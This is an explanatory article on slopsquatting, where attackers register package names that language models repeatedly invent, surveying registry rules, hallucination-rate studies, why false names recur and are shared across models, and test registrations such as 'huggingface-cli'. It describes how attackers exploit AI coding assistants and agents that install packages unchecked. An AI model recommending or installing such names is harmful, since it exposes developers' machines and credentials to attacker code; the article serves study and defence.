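# How attackers exploit predictable AI errors and the people who trust them

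## Hallucination, trust calibration and open registries

A developer asks an AI coding assistant how to read an unusual file format. The assistant replies with a few lines of code and a command to install a package, a bundle of reusable code that those lines need, but it has made up the package's name. If nobody has registered that name, the command fails and the developer loses a minute. But if someone has noticed that the assistant tends to produce the name and has registered it, the command installs that person's code on the developer's machine.

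Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, repeat some of their false answers, so an attacker who knows one in advance can prepare for the people who will act on it. The attacker may register a package name that models invent, which security researchers call slopsquatting, or do the same with a web address or a code repository. Attackers can also cause errors themselves by publishing false material where AI systems will find and repeat it. These attacks require only a public place where anyone can claim a name or publish a page, and a person or program that acts on the model's answer without checking who registered the name or published the page. The attacker doesn't have to break into the model or the victim's computer.

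### Invented names and open registries

A hallucination is a false statement or non-existent reference that a language model presents as real. Models build text from likely continuations, so they can produce a plausible name for something that doesn't exist. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) regards such errors as a structural consequence of this method, which better engineering can make rarer but not eliminate. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a court brief containing six case citations that a model had made up. Invented references are hard to detect from the wording because they come in the same fluent, confident prose as true ones.

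After a model invents a package name, anyone can create a package with that name, and a developer who looks it up will then find it. This is an important difference from an invented court case, because nobody can create an old ruling after a model has cited it.

This is possible because developers install packages by name from public services called registries. The largest are PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript. They hold millions of packages, and Spracklen and colleagues describe their uploads as anonymous and without rigorous oversight. A package usually depends on others, which the installer also fetches, so a single command can install dozens of packages whose names the developer has never read.

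PyPI gives a project name to whoever registers it first. Under its *Name Retention* policy, someone who runs a project elsewhere and finds its name taken on PyPI can't have the name transferred on that ground, even if their project has become well known and the one on PyPI has not. The policy does allow for trademark complaints and for owners who can't be reached, and the maintainers keep certain names unavailable for security reasons. They also remove malware, as well as packages that are empty or do nothing, which they treat as name squatting. Read literally, the squatting rule also covers a researcher who registers an empty package under an invented name to keep attackers from using it. But these removal rules apply only after somebody has published a project.

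Web addresses work in a similar way. Companies called registrars sell most unclaimed domain names to the first customer who pays the fee. On code-hosting sites such as GitHub, the first person to sign up with an unclaimed account name gets it, along with the right to create any repository address that begins with it. This rule makes it easy to contribute, which is a large part of why the registries are so useful. It also means that visitors cannot tell from a name's existence who holds it.

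### Why installing a package can run its author's code

Installing a package can run code as well as copy files. pip's *Secure installs*, part of the manual for Python's standard installer, says that pip does not check for remote tampering by default and that using it "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". The risk at this stage comes mainly from source distributions, which have to be built on the user's machine by running code that the package's author wrote. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3721* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, treats this risk as common knowledge and describes installing a source distribution from an untrusted index as already unsafe.

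npm has recently become stricter. Authors can attach scripts to a package that run before, during or after installation, and for years the installer ran them automatically. In June 2026 GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) gave notice that this would stop, and GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) confirmed the change in July. From version 12, a dependency's install scripts run only if the user has explicitly allowed them. So it is no longer accurate to say that installing any package runs its author's code, at least for people who have upgraded.

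That helps someone who has installed the wrong package less than one might hope, because people install packages to use them, and using a package runs its code. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* lists four points at which a package can run code: one at installation, one when a program imports the package, and two every time Python starts. In March 2026, a malicious release of litellm, a library for calling language models, ran whenever Python started and sent cloud credentials to the attacker's server. Six weeks later, a compromised release of another library, lightning, ran malicious code on import. Both were genuine packages that attackers had tampered with, not invented names, but code published under an invented name could run at the same points.

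An agent is an AI system that can act as well as answer, for example by running commands or opening web pages. A person using an ordinary chatbot still has to copy the install command and might hesitate, but an agent can produce the package name and run the command itself, with whatever access to files and passwords its user has given it.

### Older attacks on names

Attackers exploited mistakes in names long before language models wrote code. Typosquatting means registering a name close to a popular one and waiting for people to enter it by mistake. The conference talk *Pip install malware* gives goggle.com as a classic example from the web. In package registries, the security company Snyk explains, attackers count on developers who make a slight typing error or misremember the exact name. Snyk gives the example of PyYAML, a Python library that developers install under one name and refer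 to in their code under a shorter one. Someone who guesses the package name from the code may request the wrong package.

Dependency confusion works even when nobody makes a slip. Many companies keep their own packages in a private registry and refer to them by name. In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan described what happens when an outsider publishes a package with the same name on the public registry. As Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* explains, the outsider gives the package a higher version number, and the company's systems install it instead of the internal one. Willison (2021), in a note on Birsan's work, pointed to a pip option that does this by checking public and private registries together and taking the highest version. Birsan's test packages got into more than 35 technology companies, including Microsoft, Uber and Tesla, according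 to Sonatype's *Dependency Hijacking Attack Hits Over 35 Tech Companies*. Willison reports that Birsan earned over $130,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws.

In typosquatting and dependency confusion, the attacker's package competes with a genuine one. A developer who mistyped a name had the right one in mind and can spot the difference. When a model has invented the name, there may be no original to compare it with, and the developer has typed everything correctly. The developer's mistake was believing the model's answer, and there is a separate, much older body of research on that kind of mistake.

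### Trust calibration and overreliance

The research developed around autopilots, alarms and factory control systems. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined terms for the ways people go wrong with automation, including "misuse" and "disuse", neither of which implies bad intent. Misuse is relying too much on a machine, such as by failing to monitor it or letting it bias decisions. Disuse is neglecting a machine that would have helped, often because it has given false alarms.

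Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) added an account of how people ought to rely on automation. They treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and it doesn't always follow from trust, since a person may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capability overtrust, and give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust is too little trust for what the machine can do, as among the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. They advise designers to aim for appropriate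 trust rather than greater trust.

They also ask that trust be specific, meaning that it should follow the capability of each function of a machine and not only that of the whole. A small example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time when it explains error messages and 60% of the time when it recommends packages for obscure tasks. Suppose also that a check takes five minutes and catches any mistake, while a mistake that slips through costs twenty minutes. If *p* is the chance of a mistake, *L* the loss from an uncaught one and *c* the cost of checking, then checking pays when

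*p* × *L* > *c*.

For an error message, the expected loss is 0.05 × 20, or one minute, so it makes sense to accept the explanation without checking. For a package, it is 0.40 × 20, or eight minutes, so the check is worth making. If the two tasks come up equally often, a user with only a general impression of the assistant will come to think it is right about 78% of the time, which gives an expected loss of about 4.5 minutes for either task. That is less time than a check takes, so the user checks nothing. The user's estimate is correct on average, but the user still accepts every package recommendation, including the four in ten that are bad.

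Overreliance is accepting a system's output more readily than its reliability warrants. Ibrahim and colleagues, who review the idea for language models, stress that it is a behaviour rather than a feeling. A programmer in a hurry can install a package without much faith in it, because people also rely on systems to save time and effort. Ibrahim and colleagues also report a common alternative definition, which counts any adoption of a wrong output as overreliance. By that definition, the user who sensibly accepts the 95% explanations overrelies one time in twenty. Lee and See allow that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though some outcomes will be wrong. This seems the better way to judge a habit, as opposed to a single decision, but it assumes that the person can reasonably estimate *p* and *L*.

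### The assumption that nobody profits from the error

In nearly all of this work, the errors come from the machine and its circumstances. Lee and See blame design errors, maintenance problems and unanticipated variability. They observe that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, so people can base their trust partly on the purpose it was built for. Parasuraman and Riley use the term "abuse" for designers and managers automating a job without due regard for the people doing it. Ibrahim and colleagues, writing about chatbots, trace overreliance to a mismatch between the user's expectations and the system. These accounts include users, systems and designers who may have been careless, but no attacker who has studied the system's mistakes and arranged to gain from them.

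The assumption is that *p* and *L* in the inequality above depend only on the tool and the task. They may be hard to estimate, but they do not change because somebody has noticed that people skip the check. This assumption can fail, as it did for the developer in the opening case. While the name was unclaimed, *L* was a minute's delay, and skipping the check was reasonable. Once a stranger claims the name, *L* may be everything on the machine that is worth stealing. The model's error rate has not changed, so a user who had calibrated to it perfectly would have no reason to behave differently.

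Trust researchers have written little about hostile intent. Lee and See give it only two sentences, citing a 2001 study by Bisantz and Seong in which sabotage affected people's trust differently from hardware or software failure. They suggest that for some systems it may help to distinguish "enemy intent" from undirected variation. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) state that existing work on human reliance assumes that distorted trust comes from model errors or benign design flaws. They had a reason to say so, since their own experiment fills that gap, but the older papers largely support their claim.

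Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a model, in turn pays little attention to users. In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) screened a list of 9,275 papers on the subject by keyword and similarity of wording, then by hand, and found nine that dealt meaningfully with the people who use such systems. The count is decent evidence that the two fields seldom overlap. It is a poor estimate of how much work combines them, because automatic filters can miss papers and a list about fooling models is an unlikely place to find studies of users.

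The assumption matters most for errors that recur. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results hurt operators' trust more than a large but constant one, and that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. This makes sense when only the operator acts on that knowledge, as when someone who knows that a gauge reads ten degrees high subtracts ten. Spracklen and colleagues instead describe a car's navigation system that occasionally directs a tired driver to an empty field. The error is usually a nuisance, but it can be dangerous if someone has learned where the system goes wrong and is waiting there.

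## Why models repeat the same false names

An invented package name is useful to an attacker only if a model will give it again to someone else. That depends on repetition and sharing. Repetition means that a single model gives the same invented name when people ask it the same or a similar question. Sharing means that different models produce the same invented name, so whoever registers it can reach users of several products at once.

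Error rates measure neither. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that models A and B each invent 5% of the package names they give. Model A spreads its inventions evenly over 1,000 names, while model B invents the same name every time. If *e* is a model's error rate and *q* is the share of its inventions that go to one particular name, the chance that any given recommendation is that name is

*e* × *q*.

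For each of model A's names this comes to 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000, and for model B's only false name it is one in 20. People who install whatever the model recommends run into invented names equally often with either model. But if both models have the same number of users, someone who registered one name would reach a thousand times as many of model B's users as model A's. Even if developers cut model B's error rate to 1%, its false name would still come up 200 times as often as any of model A's.

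### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that later studies use as their baseline. They described it in *We Have a Package for You!* and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Half of their prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The other half were coding tasks that a language model wrote from the official descriptions of widely downloaded packages. They tested 16 models in Python and 14 of those in JavaScript, which produced 576,000 code samples.

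Code doesn't always show which packages to install, because the name it imports can differ from the package's name. PyYAML, for example, is imported as `yaml`. The researchers collected names from any install commands the model had written, and also asked it which packages its code required and which the task required. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the full lists of PyPI and npm packages from 10 January 2024. An invented name that someone had already registered by then was counted as real, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

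The models mentioned packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of those mentions were invented, including 205,474 different false names. This share, the mention-level rate, averaged 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models, which anyone can download and run. Thirteen of the 16 models were open, so the overall figure mostly describes them. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. An earlier, smaller test by the security researcher Lanyado found rates above 20% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, four to six times as high as Spracklen and colleagues found for the same models. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on the questions and the method of counting.

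### Repetition and sharing in the 2024 models

To test repetition, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had already led a model to invent a package name and ran each of them ten more times. They ran the test in Python with four of the models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B. The original false name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. It returned more than once in 58% of cases and exactly once in only about 3%.

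Invented names tended to come back either in all ten tries or in none. If every name had an even chance of returning on each try, only about one in a thousand would return all ten times, and about one in a thousand would never return. So models seem to invent two different kinds of name, slips that they hardly ever repeat and answers that they give nearly every time someone asks the same question.

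The 43% needs careful interpretation because it applies to names that had already appeared once, and names that a model produces often are more likely to be among them. The test also repeated each prompt word for word, whereas real users phrase the same request in different ways.

The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. Every model invented more names as the temperature rose. OpenAI's models changed little between 0 and 1, and most products run at 0.7 to 1. They got much worse between 1 and 2. At a temperature of 2, GPT-3.5 invented 31.8% of its names and GPT-4 invented 8.9%. The open models allow settings up to 5, and at the top of that range they gave more invented names than real ones.

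A low temperature therefore reduces errors, but there is little reason to expect the remaining ones to be less predictable. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks its most likely continuation, so if that is a false name, the model repeats it every time. Spracklen and colleagues also barred the models from choosing unlikely words. This should have reduced errors if invented names came mostly from the model picking unlikely words, but the error rate rose slightly, by 1.16% on average. They infer that a model that always chose its most probable option would still invent packages.

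Different models shared invented names much less often than individual models repeated them. Of the distinct invented names, 81% came from only one model. This surprised the researchers, because several of their 16 models belonged to the same families and presumably shared training data. But the 81% counts each distinct name once, however often it appeared, so it is a poor measure of how often users of different models would meet the same false name.

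### Five models from 2026

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in late April 2026. Each model answered each question once, which gave 199,840 answers. The current version of the paper is the fourth, from November 2026, and it reports these rates:

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented name |
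|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

All five mention-level rates lie between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the 5.2% average of the commercial models in the 2024 study. On these questions, the newer models do about as well as the better models of 2024. The main change is that DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model in the group, no longer does worse than the commercial ones. The ranking depends on whether the rate is calculated by mention or by answer (last column). GPT-5.4-mini is the worst of the five by mentions but the best by answers, largely because it refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions.

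The false names that all five models share are also the ones they give most often. The models invented 2,282 different names, and 104 of these, under 5%, are universal names, which all five models produced. But the universal names account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions that Churilov counts across the models, or 42%. They came up about 26 times each on average, while the other names came up fewer than twice. Part of this gap exists because a name needs at least five mentions to be universal, but 26 is far above that minimum.

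Churilov did not ask any model the same question twice, but a universal name with 26 mentions still appeared about five times per model. Answers with any invented names contained only about 1.2 of them on average, so most of those mentions must come from different questions. The 2024 test found that false names recur when the same prompt is repeated, and these figures suggest that some also recur when the prompt changes.

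Churilov measures the overlap between two models by dividing the number of invented names they share by the number of different names that either invented. This ratio averages 0.219 across pairs and ranges from 0.173 to 0.342. The highest ratio is for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which shared 344 of 1,005 names. On average, about half of the names either model invented also appeared on the other's list, a larger share than the ratio might suggest. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of the lowest ratios, 0.176, even though they come from the same company.

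### Superseded figures

Several numbers from the first three versions of this paper still circulate, and the November version replaces them.

| Quantity | Versions 1–3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented share of package mentions | 4.62–6.10% | 3.63–5.02% |
| Universal names | 127 | 104 |
| Universal names that an outsider could register | 53 | no new estimate |
| Average overlap between two models | 0.222 | 0.219 |

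The earlier versions compared names with fixed lists from 2025, so they counted some packages published after the lists but before the test as invented. They also counted a Python package's import name as invented when it differed from the install name, even though the code was correct. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098, and 189 of the 296 removed mentions were correct import lines of this kind.

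For the new version, Churilov looked up every remaining candidate in the live registries, using two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as invented only if no package had that name when the model gave its answer. The universal list shrank mainly because 26 of its Python names came from correct import lines. The old count of 127 was also wrong, since the stored data gave 139.

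The figure of 53 came from outside reviewers. PyPI's security team judged that outsiders could register 41 of the Python names on the old list, and the security company Socket found 12 such names for npm. PyPI's team did not say which 41 it meant, and the Python part of the list has since changed, so nobody can update the figure by subtracting the deleted names. Outsiders certainly can't register four of the universal npm names, because these begin with a prefix that belongs to an existing organisation, and only that organisation can publish under it. Names that outsiders can register may also stay unregistered, and only about 1% of all the invented names were registered within six months.

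The paper has needed such large corrections that its current numbers also call for some caution. But its main findings held up under the new, much stricter checks. Every model does worse in Python than in JavaScript, and all five models share a substantial set of false names.

These rates have other limits. The models answered without looking anything up, so the rates don't describe a coding agent that searches a registry before it recommends a package. The questions have been public since January 2025 and may be in the newer models' training data, which would make those models look better than they are. Some rarer import names probably still count as errors. Developers have released stronger models since April 2026.

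### Smaller models and different tests

Rates are far higher among small open models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (August 2026) measured eight of them before applying any defence. Within each family, the average mention-level rate was lower for the larger models, falling from 39.2% to 20.9% for DeepSeek, from 38.2% to 18.4% for Gemma and from 47.9% to 27.6% for Qwen. The highest single rate was 63.1%, for a small Qwen model writing Rust. Prompts that produced long lists of packages tended to produce a higher share of false ones.

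*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) reports rates from 0.22% to 46.15%. This range is often quoted beside these figures, but it has a different unit, the share of prompts that led to at least one invented package. The study tested 11 models in Python, JavaScript and Rust, combining seven ways of phrasing a request with 13 tasks and repeating each request five times. Each model gave 455 answers per language, so the lowest rate, 0.22%, is a single answer. The researchers also counted a package as invented if someone first registered it after the model's training data ended, which is sensible because the model could not have learned its name.

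Larger models again had lower error rates in this study (the correlation was −0.54), and so did models with higher scores on HumanEval, a standard test of programming ability (−0.79). Models specialised for code did no better than general ones.

Krishna and colleagues also distinguish natural hallucinations, which a model produces unprompted, from induced ones, where the user's request already contains the false name. The rate of induced hallucinations was nearly double that of natural ones, although the researchers ran fewer tests of the induced kind. *Refusing the Impossible* (September 2026) describes a request for help with a non-existent npm package that fooled 16 of 17 models. One of them replied with an install command, sample code and a security tip. In another case, the model with the lowest error rate of the 17 attributed a non-existent package to Microsoft. These results show how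 readily models accept a false premise, but the agreement among the 16 is not evidence that different models invent the same names, because all of them got the name from the user.

### Why models guess

The best-developed theory of hallucination comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published a revised version in *Nature*. Their argument begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They compare producing a valid answer with the apparently easier job of judging whether a given answer is valid. One can use any language model as such a judge by calling an answer valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. They then prove that

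error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The misjudgement rate is how often this judge is wrong on an equal mix of valid text and random errors. |*V*| is the number of valid answers, |*E*| is the number of plausible wrong ones, and *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the training text. The last two terms are small when there are many ways to be wrong and the model has fitted its data well. A model that is a poor judge of package names must therefore produce many false ones, even if its training text contained no errors. The theory also gives a rough minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

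Later stages of training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, so guessing always beats abstaining. If a wrong answer lost *L* points, a guess would earn an average of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points and would beat abstaining only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of three points, for instance, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Only one of the ten influential tests they examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

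The mathematical part of this is proven, but the proof concerns models before the later stages of training. The claim about tests is plausible but has less direct support. In the paper's experiment, a simple method of reducing errors lowered the accuracy scores of four leading models, which would give developers a reason not to adopt the method. The experiment doesn't show how much of today's error rate comes from such decisions.

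Two findings about packages fit the theory that training rewards giving some answer over giving none. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) describes a small Llama model that answered a single request with a mixture of real and invented packages. The paper argues that the model failed to separate real names from plausible false ones, and did not simply lack knowledge of packages. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular package names were valid, and three could identify their own inventions with more than 75% accuracy. So a model may give a false name even though it would reject that name if asked whether it was valid.

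### Why the guess repeats

None of this explains why a model would make the same guess each time, and in most of the theory's own examples the guesses differ. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model three times for one author's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates. Three popular models also gave three different wrong titles for his dissertation.

Models probably repeat the same false package names because they have only a few likely candidates to guess from. Wrong guesses at a birthday scatter, since every day of the year is about equally plausible, but a package name usually describes what the package does and follows the habits of its language. Churilov suggests that models overextend these naming conventions. For example, the JavaScript framework Ember supplies some of its parts under names that look like separate packages, although they come only with the main package. All five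 models told users to install some of these parts by name.

Spracklen and colleagues concluded in their 2024 study that most invented names are not simple misspellings. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names in the study were within two characters of a real package, while 48.6% were at least six characters away. The study also found that 8.7% were real JavaScript packages, so models sometimes give a genuine name in the wrong language. But 54 of the 104 universal names are a single character away from a registered package, and they account for 58% of the universal names' mentions. A few of these matches must be chance, since PyPI and npm have some five million registered names.

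The effect of naming conventions is harder to test than these examples suggest, because studies disagree about which languages do worse. In the 2024 study, JavaScript had a higher error rate than Python (21.3% against 15.8%), which Spracklen and colleagues attributed, according to Churilov, to npm's larger and more fragmented stock of names. Krishna and colleagues found that JavaScript did best of their three languages and suggested that npm's size was part of the reason, because an arbitrary name is more likely to exist when so many are taken. Since npm's size has been used to explain both a high error rate and a low one, it is a weak explanation for either. Churilov also found that Python did worse than JavaScript, for all five models, and points to Python's greater mix of naming styles.

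Another proposal is that models invent names when asked about things newer than their training data. The 2024 study partly supports this: all 16 models invented more Python packages, about 10% more on average, when the question concerned a topic or package that had become popular in 2023. But when Churilov reused the questions in 2026, with models whose training data must extend well beyond 2023, the rate was still higher for the newer Stack Overflow questions (3.10%) than for the older ones (2.28%). The cause may be that less has been written about the newer topics, rather than that they are missing from the training data. Models also rarely seem to be recalling packages that used to exist. Of the 12,871 packages that had disappeared from PyPI since 2020–2022, only 133 were among the invented names.

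As models improve, a larger share of their mistakes may be ones they make consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if a model gives essentially the same wrong answer in its most probable response and in 15 random samples. They tested nine models from the Qwen and Llama families on science and trivia questions. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The larger models therefore made fewer errors overall, but the errors that remained were more predictable. The questions were not about packages. The researchers did not establish the cause, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training.

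The *Nature* paper contains similar evidence for more recent models, although Kalai and colleagues collected it for another purpose. They tested a way to reduce errors in which a model answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and kept its answer only if it judged the two to be consistent. Subtracting the published scores gives the share of questions that each model got wrong with and without this check. The check left about a third of the errors in place for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and about two-thirds for Claude Opus 4.5. In those cases the model had given two wrong answers that agreed, or that it judged to agree. Two answers are a much weaker test than 15, but the result shows that leading models from late 2025 still repeated many of their mistakes.

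### Why different models agree

Outside code, different models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same underlying design, and between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

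Later work also finds that models tend to make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that models which failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models forecasting the answers to 568 questions. An unexpected event will push the errors of any group of forecasters in the same direction, but the paper puts the usual correlation for people at only 0.1 to 0.3.

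One result seems to conflict with these. Tan and colleagues found that, on questions where one Qwen model made self-consistent errors, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Much of the difference comes from what each study counts. The 9.6% includes questions that the Llama model answered correctly, while the 60% of Kim and colleagues covers only questions that both models got wrong. Multiple-choice questions also allow only a few wrong answers, one of which may be especially tempting. Inventing a package name is more like answering an open question, so the 60% is a poor guide to how many false names two models will share. These studies do show that models from different companies can make the same errors, and that greater accuracy does not prevent this.

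Churilov suggests that shared training text, as well as naming conventions, leads models to repeat the same false package names. Companies collect much of the same public writing, so if many tutorials use an informal name for a package, several models may learn it. This is plausible because the import lines behind the corrections show how often code uses a name other than the one that installs the package. The large overlap between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini could also reflect common sources, but Churilov points out that similar naming habits would produce the same pattern. The small overlap between the two Claude models suggests that a common developer is not the main cause, as does the 2024 finding that models of the same family mostly invented different names.

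To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what text each model learned from, which companies do not publish for most leading models. Spracklen and colleagues therefore treat the precise causes as an open question. If the shared false names come from public text or a widespread convention, training one company's model to stop giving a particular name will not make other companies' models less likely to give it.

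## Registering package names that models invent

Slopsquatting means registering a package name that language models invent, so that people who follow a model's advice install the registrant's code. It resembles typosquatting, which exploits a person's mistake, and dependency confusion, which exploits an installer's, but it starts with a model's mistake. It works only if a person or agent then uses the invented name.

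This makes the attacker's job simpler. In May, Microsoft (2026) described a dependency confusion campaign in which the attacker behind 33 malicious npm packages used the version number 100.100.100 to outrank any real internal version. A slopsquatter rarely needs to outrank a real package. The attack may also be harder to block. Durnas points out in *What is Slopsquatting?*, an article for the security company Aikido, that npm refuses new names that are too close to existing ones, but many invented names don't resemble any existing package.

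These attacks overlap, though. About half of the universal names, the ones that all five models in Churilov's test invented, are one character away from a registered package, so a person could type some of them by accident. People also send each other to packages that don't exist. The security researcher Charlie Eriksen (*npx Confusion*) once tried to run a package named in a database tool's documentation and got an error because nobody had registered it. If someone registers such a name, the registry's records don't show whether the people who install it got the name from a model, a manual or their own memory.

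### Origins of the idea and the word

The idea predates the word by almost two years. In *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?*, published in June 2023, Lanyado asked ChatGPT common programming questions and checked whether the packages it recommended existed. ChatGPT recommended at least one package that nobody had published in response to more than 40 of 201 questions about Node.js, which uses npm, and more than 80 of 227 questions about Python.

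Lanyado then simulated an attack, playing both attacker and victim. He published a harmless npm package under one of the false names, asked ChatGPT a similar question, and got the same name back. When he installed the package, it sent the computer's name and a file location to his server. The test showed that the steps could work in sequence, but not that strangers would follow them.

The word "slopsquatting" dates from April 2025 and combines "typosquatting" with "slop", a term for low-quality AI output. Gooding (2025), writing for the security company Socket, credits it to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation and says that Andrew Nesbitt, who runs a service that collects data on packages, made it popular.

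Churilov, following the threat model of Spracklen and colleagues, describes the attack as a chain. An attacker learns which package names models invent and registers malicious code under one of them. A developer must then get that name from a model and install the package. The attacker's part costs little. A registry account requires only an email address, and Churilov's survey of five models cost about $1,160 in usage fees.

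Attackers can't register every name that models invent. In a larger test in 2024, Lanyado also asked models about Go and .NET. Go has no central registry, and many of the invented Go packages pointed to accounts or web domains that somebody already owned. The main .NET registry reserves certain prefixes for companies such as Microsoft. According to *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a DeepLearning.AI news article, an attacker could have exploited only 2.9% of the Go prompts that produced an invented name and 21.2% of the .NET ones.

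### Lanyado's empty package

The attacker controls the first half of this chain, but the second depends on strangers receiving the name and installing the package. Lanyado tested the second half with a real package and described the result in March 2024 in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*.

Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called `huggingface-cli`, which did not exist. That was the name of a real command in software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but people got the command by installing a package called `huggingface_hub`. Lanyado uploaded an empty package named `huggingface-cli` and a second package with a nonsense name, which he used to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. In three months, the first package received over 30,000 downloads that he considered authentic.

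Lanyado also searched GitHub and found that several large companies used or recommended the package. One was the Chinese company Alibaba, which included instructions to install it in the README file, or introductory page, of a research repository. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* adds that the repository's owners later corrected the page, and that Hugging Face itself had used the false name in one of its projects until Lanyado told the company. If Lanyado had been an attacker, these companies would have been directing their users to malware.

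The experiment leaves little doubt that an outsider can get an invented name into widespread use. It is less clear how much language models contributed. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* says the downloads could have come from generated code, mistaken advice on message boards or users' own errors. This is a serious doubt for a name like `huggingface-cli`, because anyone who uses the command could assume the package has the same name. Durnas writes that Alibaba copied the install command from a model, but Lanyado's post doesn't trace it to one. Once the command was in a README, people could also run it without using a model.

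The number of downloads is also uncertain. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024, half of Lanyado's figure for a similar period, and doesn't explain the difference.

### What download counts include

Lanyado had good reason to upload the nonsense package, because much of a registry's traffic involves no user. npm explains that dozens of servers copy each new package as soon as it appears, and warns that its download counts are "definitely not the same" as numbers of users. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls PyPI's counts "highly inaccurate". Installers that reuse a saved copy lower the counts, scripts can inflate them, and mirrors (copies of the registry that other people run) can do either. PyPI Stats, a site that publishes these counts, expects mirrors to inflate the figures particularly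 for less common packages, such as a newly registered invented name.

This background traffic probably doesn't account for most of the 30,000. *Inflated download counts* (Stufft, 2013) estimated that a new PyPI package got roughly 2,000 to 3,000 downloads from what looked like mirrors. That estimate is old, but the traffic would need to have grown about tenfold to explain Lanyado's total.

Even if Lanyado subtracted the nonsense package's downloads, the remainder could overstate the number of people misled, because many software projects have an automated system that reinstalls all their packages whenever somebody changes the code. Suppose a project does this 20 times a day. It would download the package 1,800 times in 90 days, so 17 such projects would produce 30,600 downloads. A few dozen people who believed a false name could account for the whole figure. Each installation would still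 have given an attacker a chance to run code, so the count is a better measure of the potential damage than of how many people were misled.

### The name that spread through agent instructions

A second researcher registered a name that drew far fewer downloads, but there was better evidence that it came from a model. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen (2026) describes registering the npm name `react-codeshift` on 14 January 2026. The name looks like a blend of two real tools for rewriting code, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Eriksen found it while searching public code and documentation for commands that used non-existent packages, and it appeared in 237 GitHub repositories.

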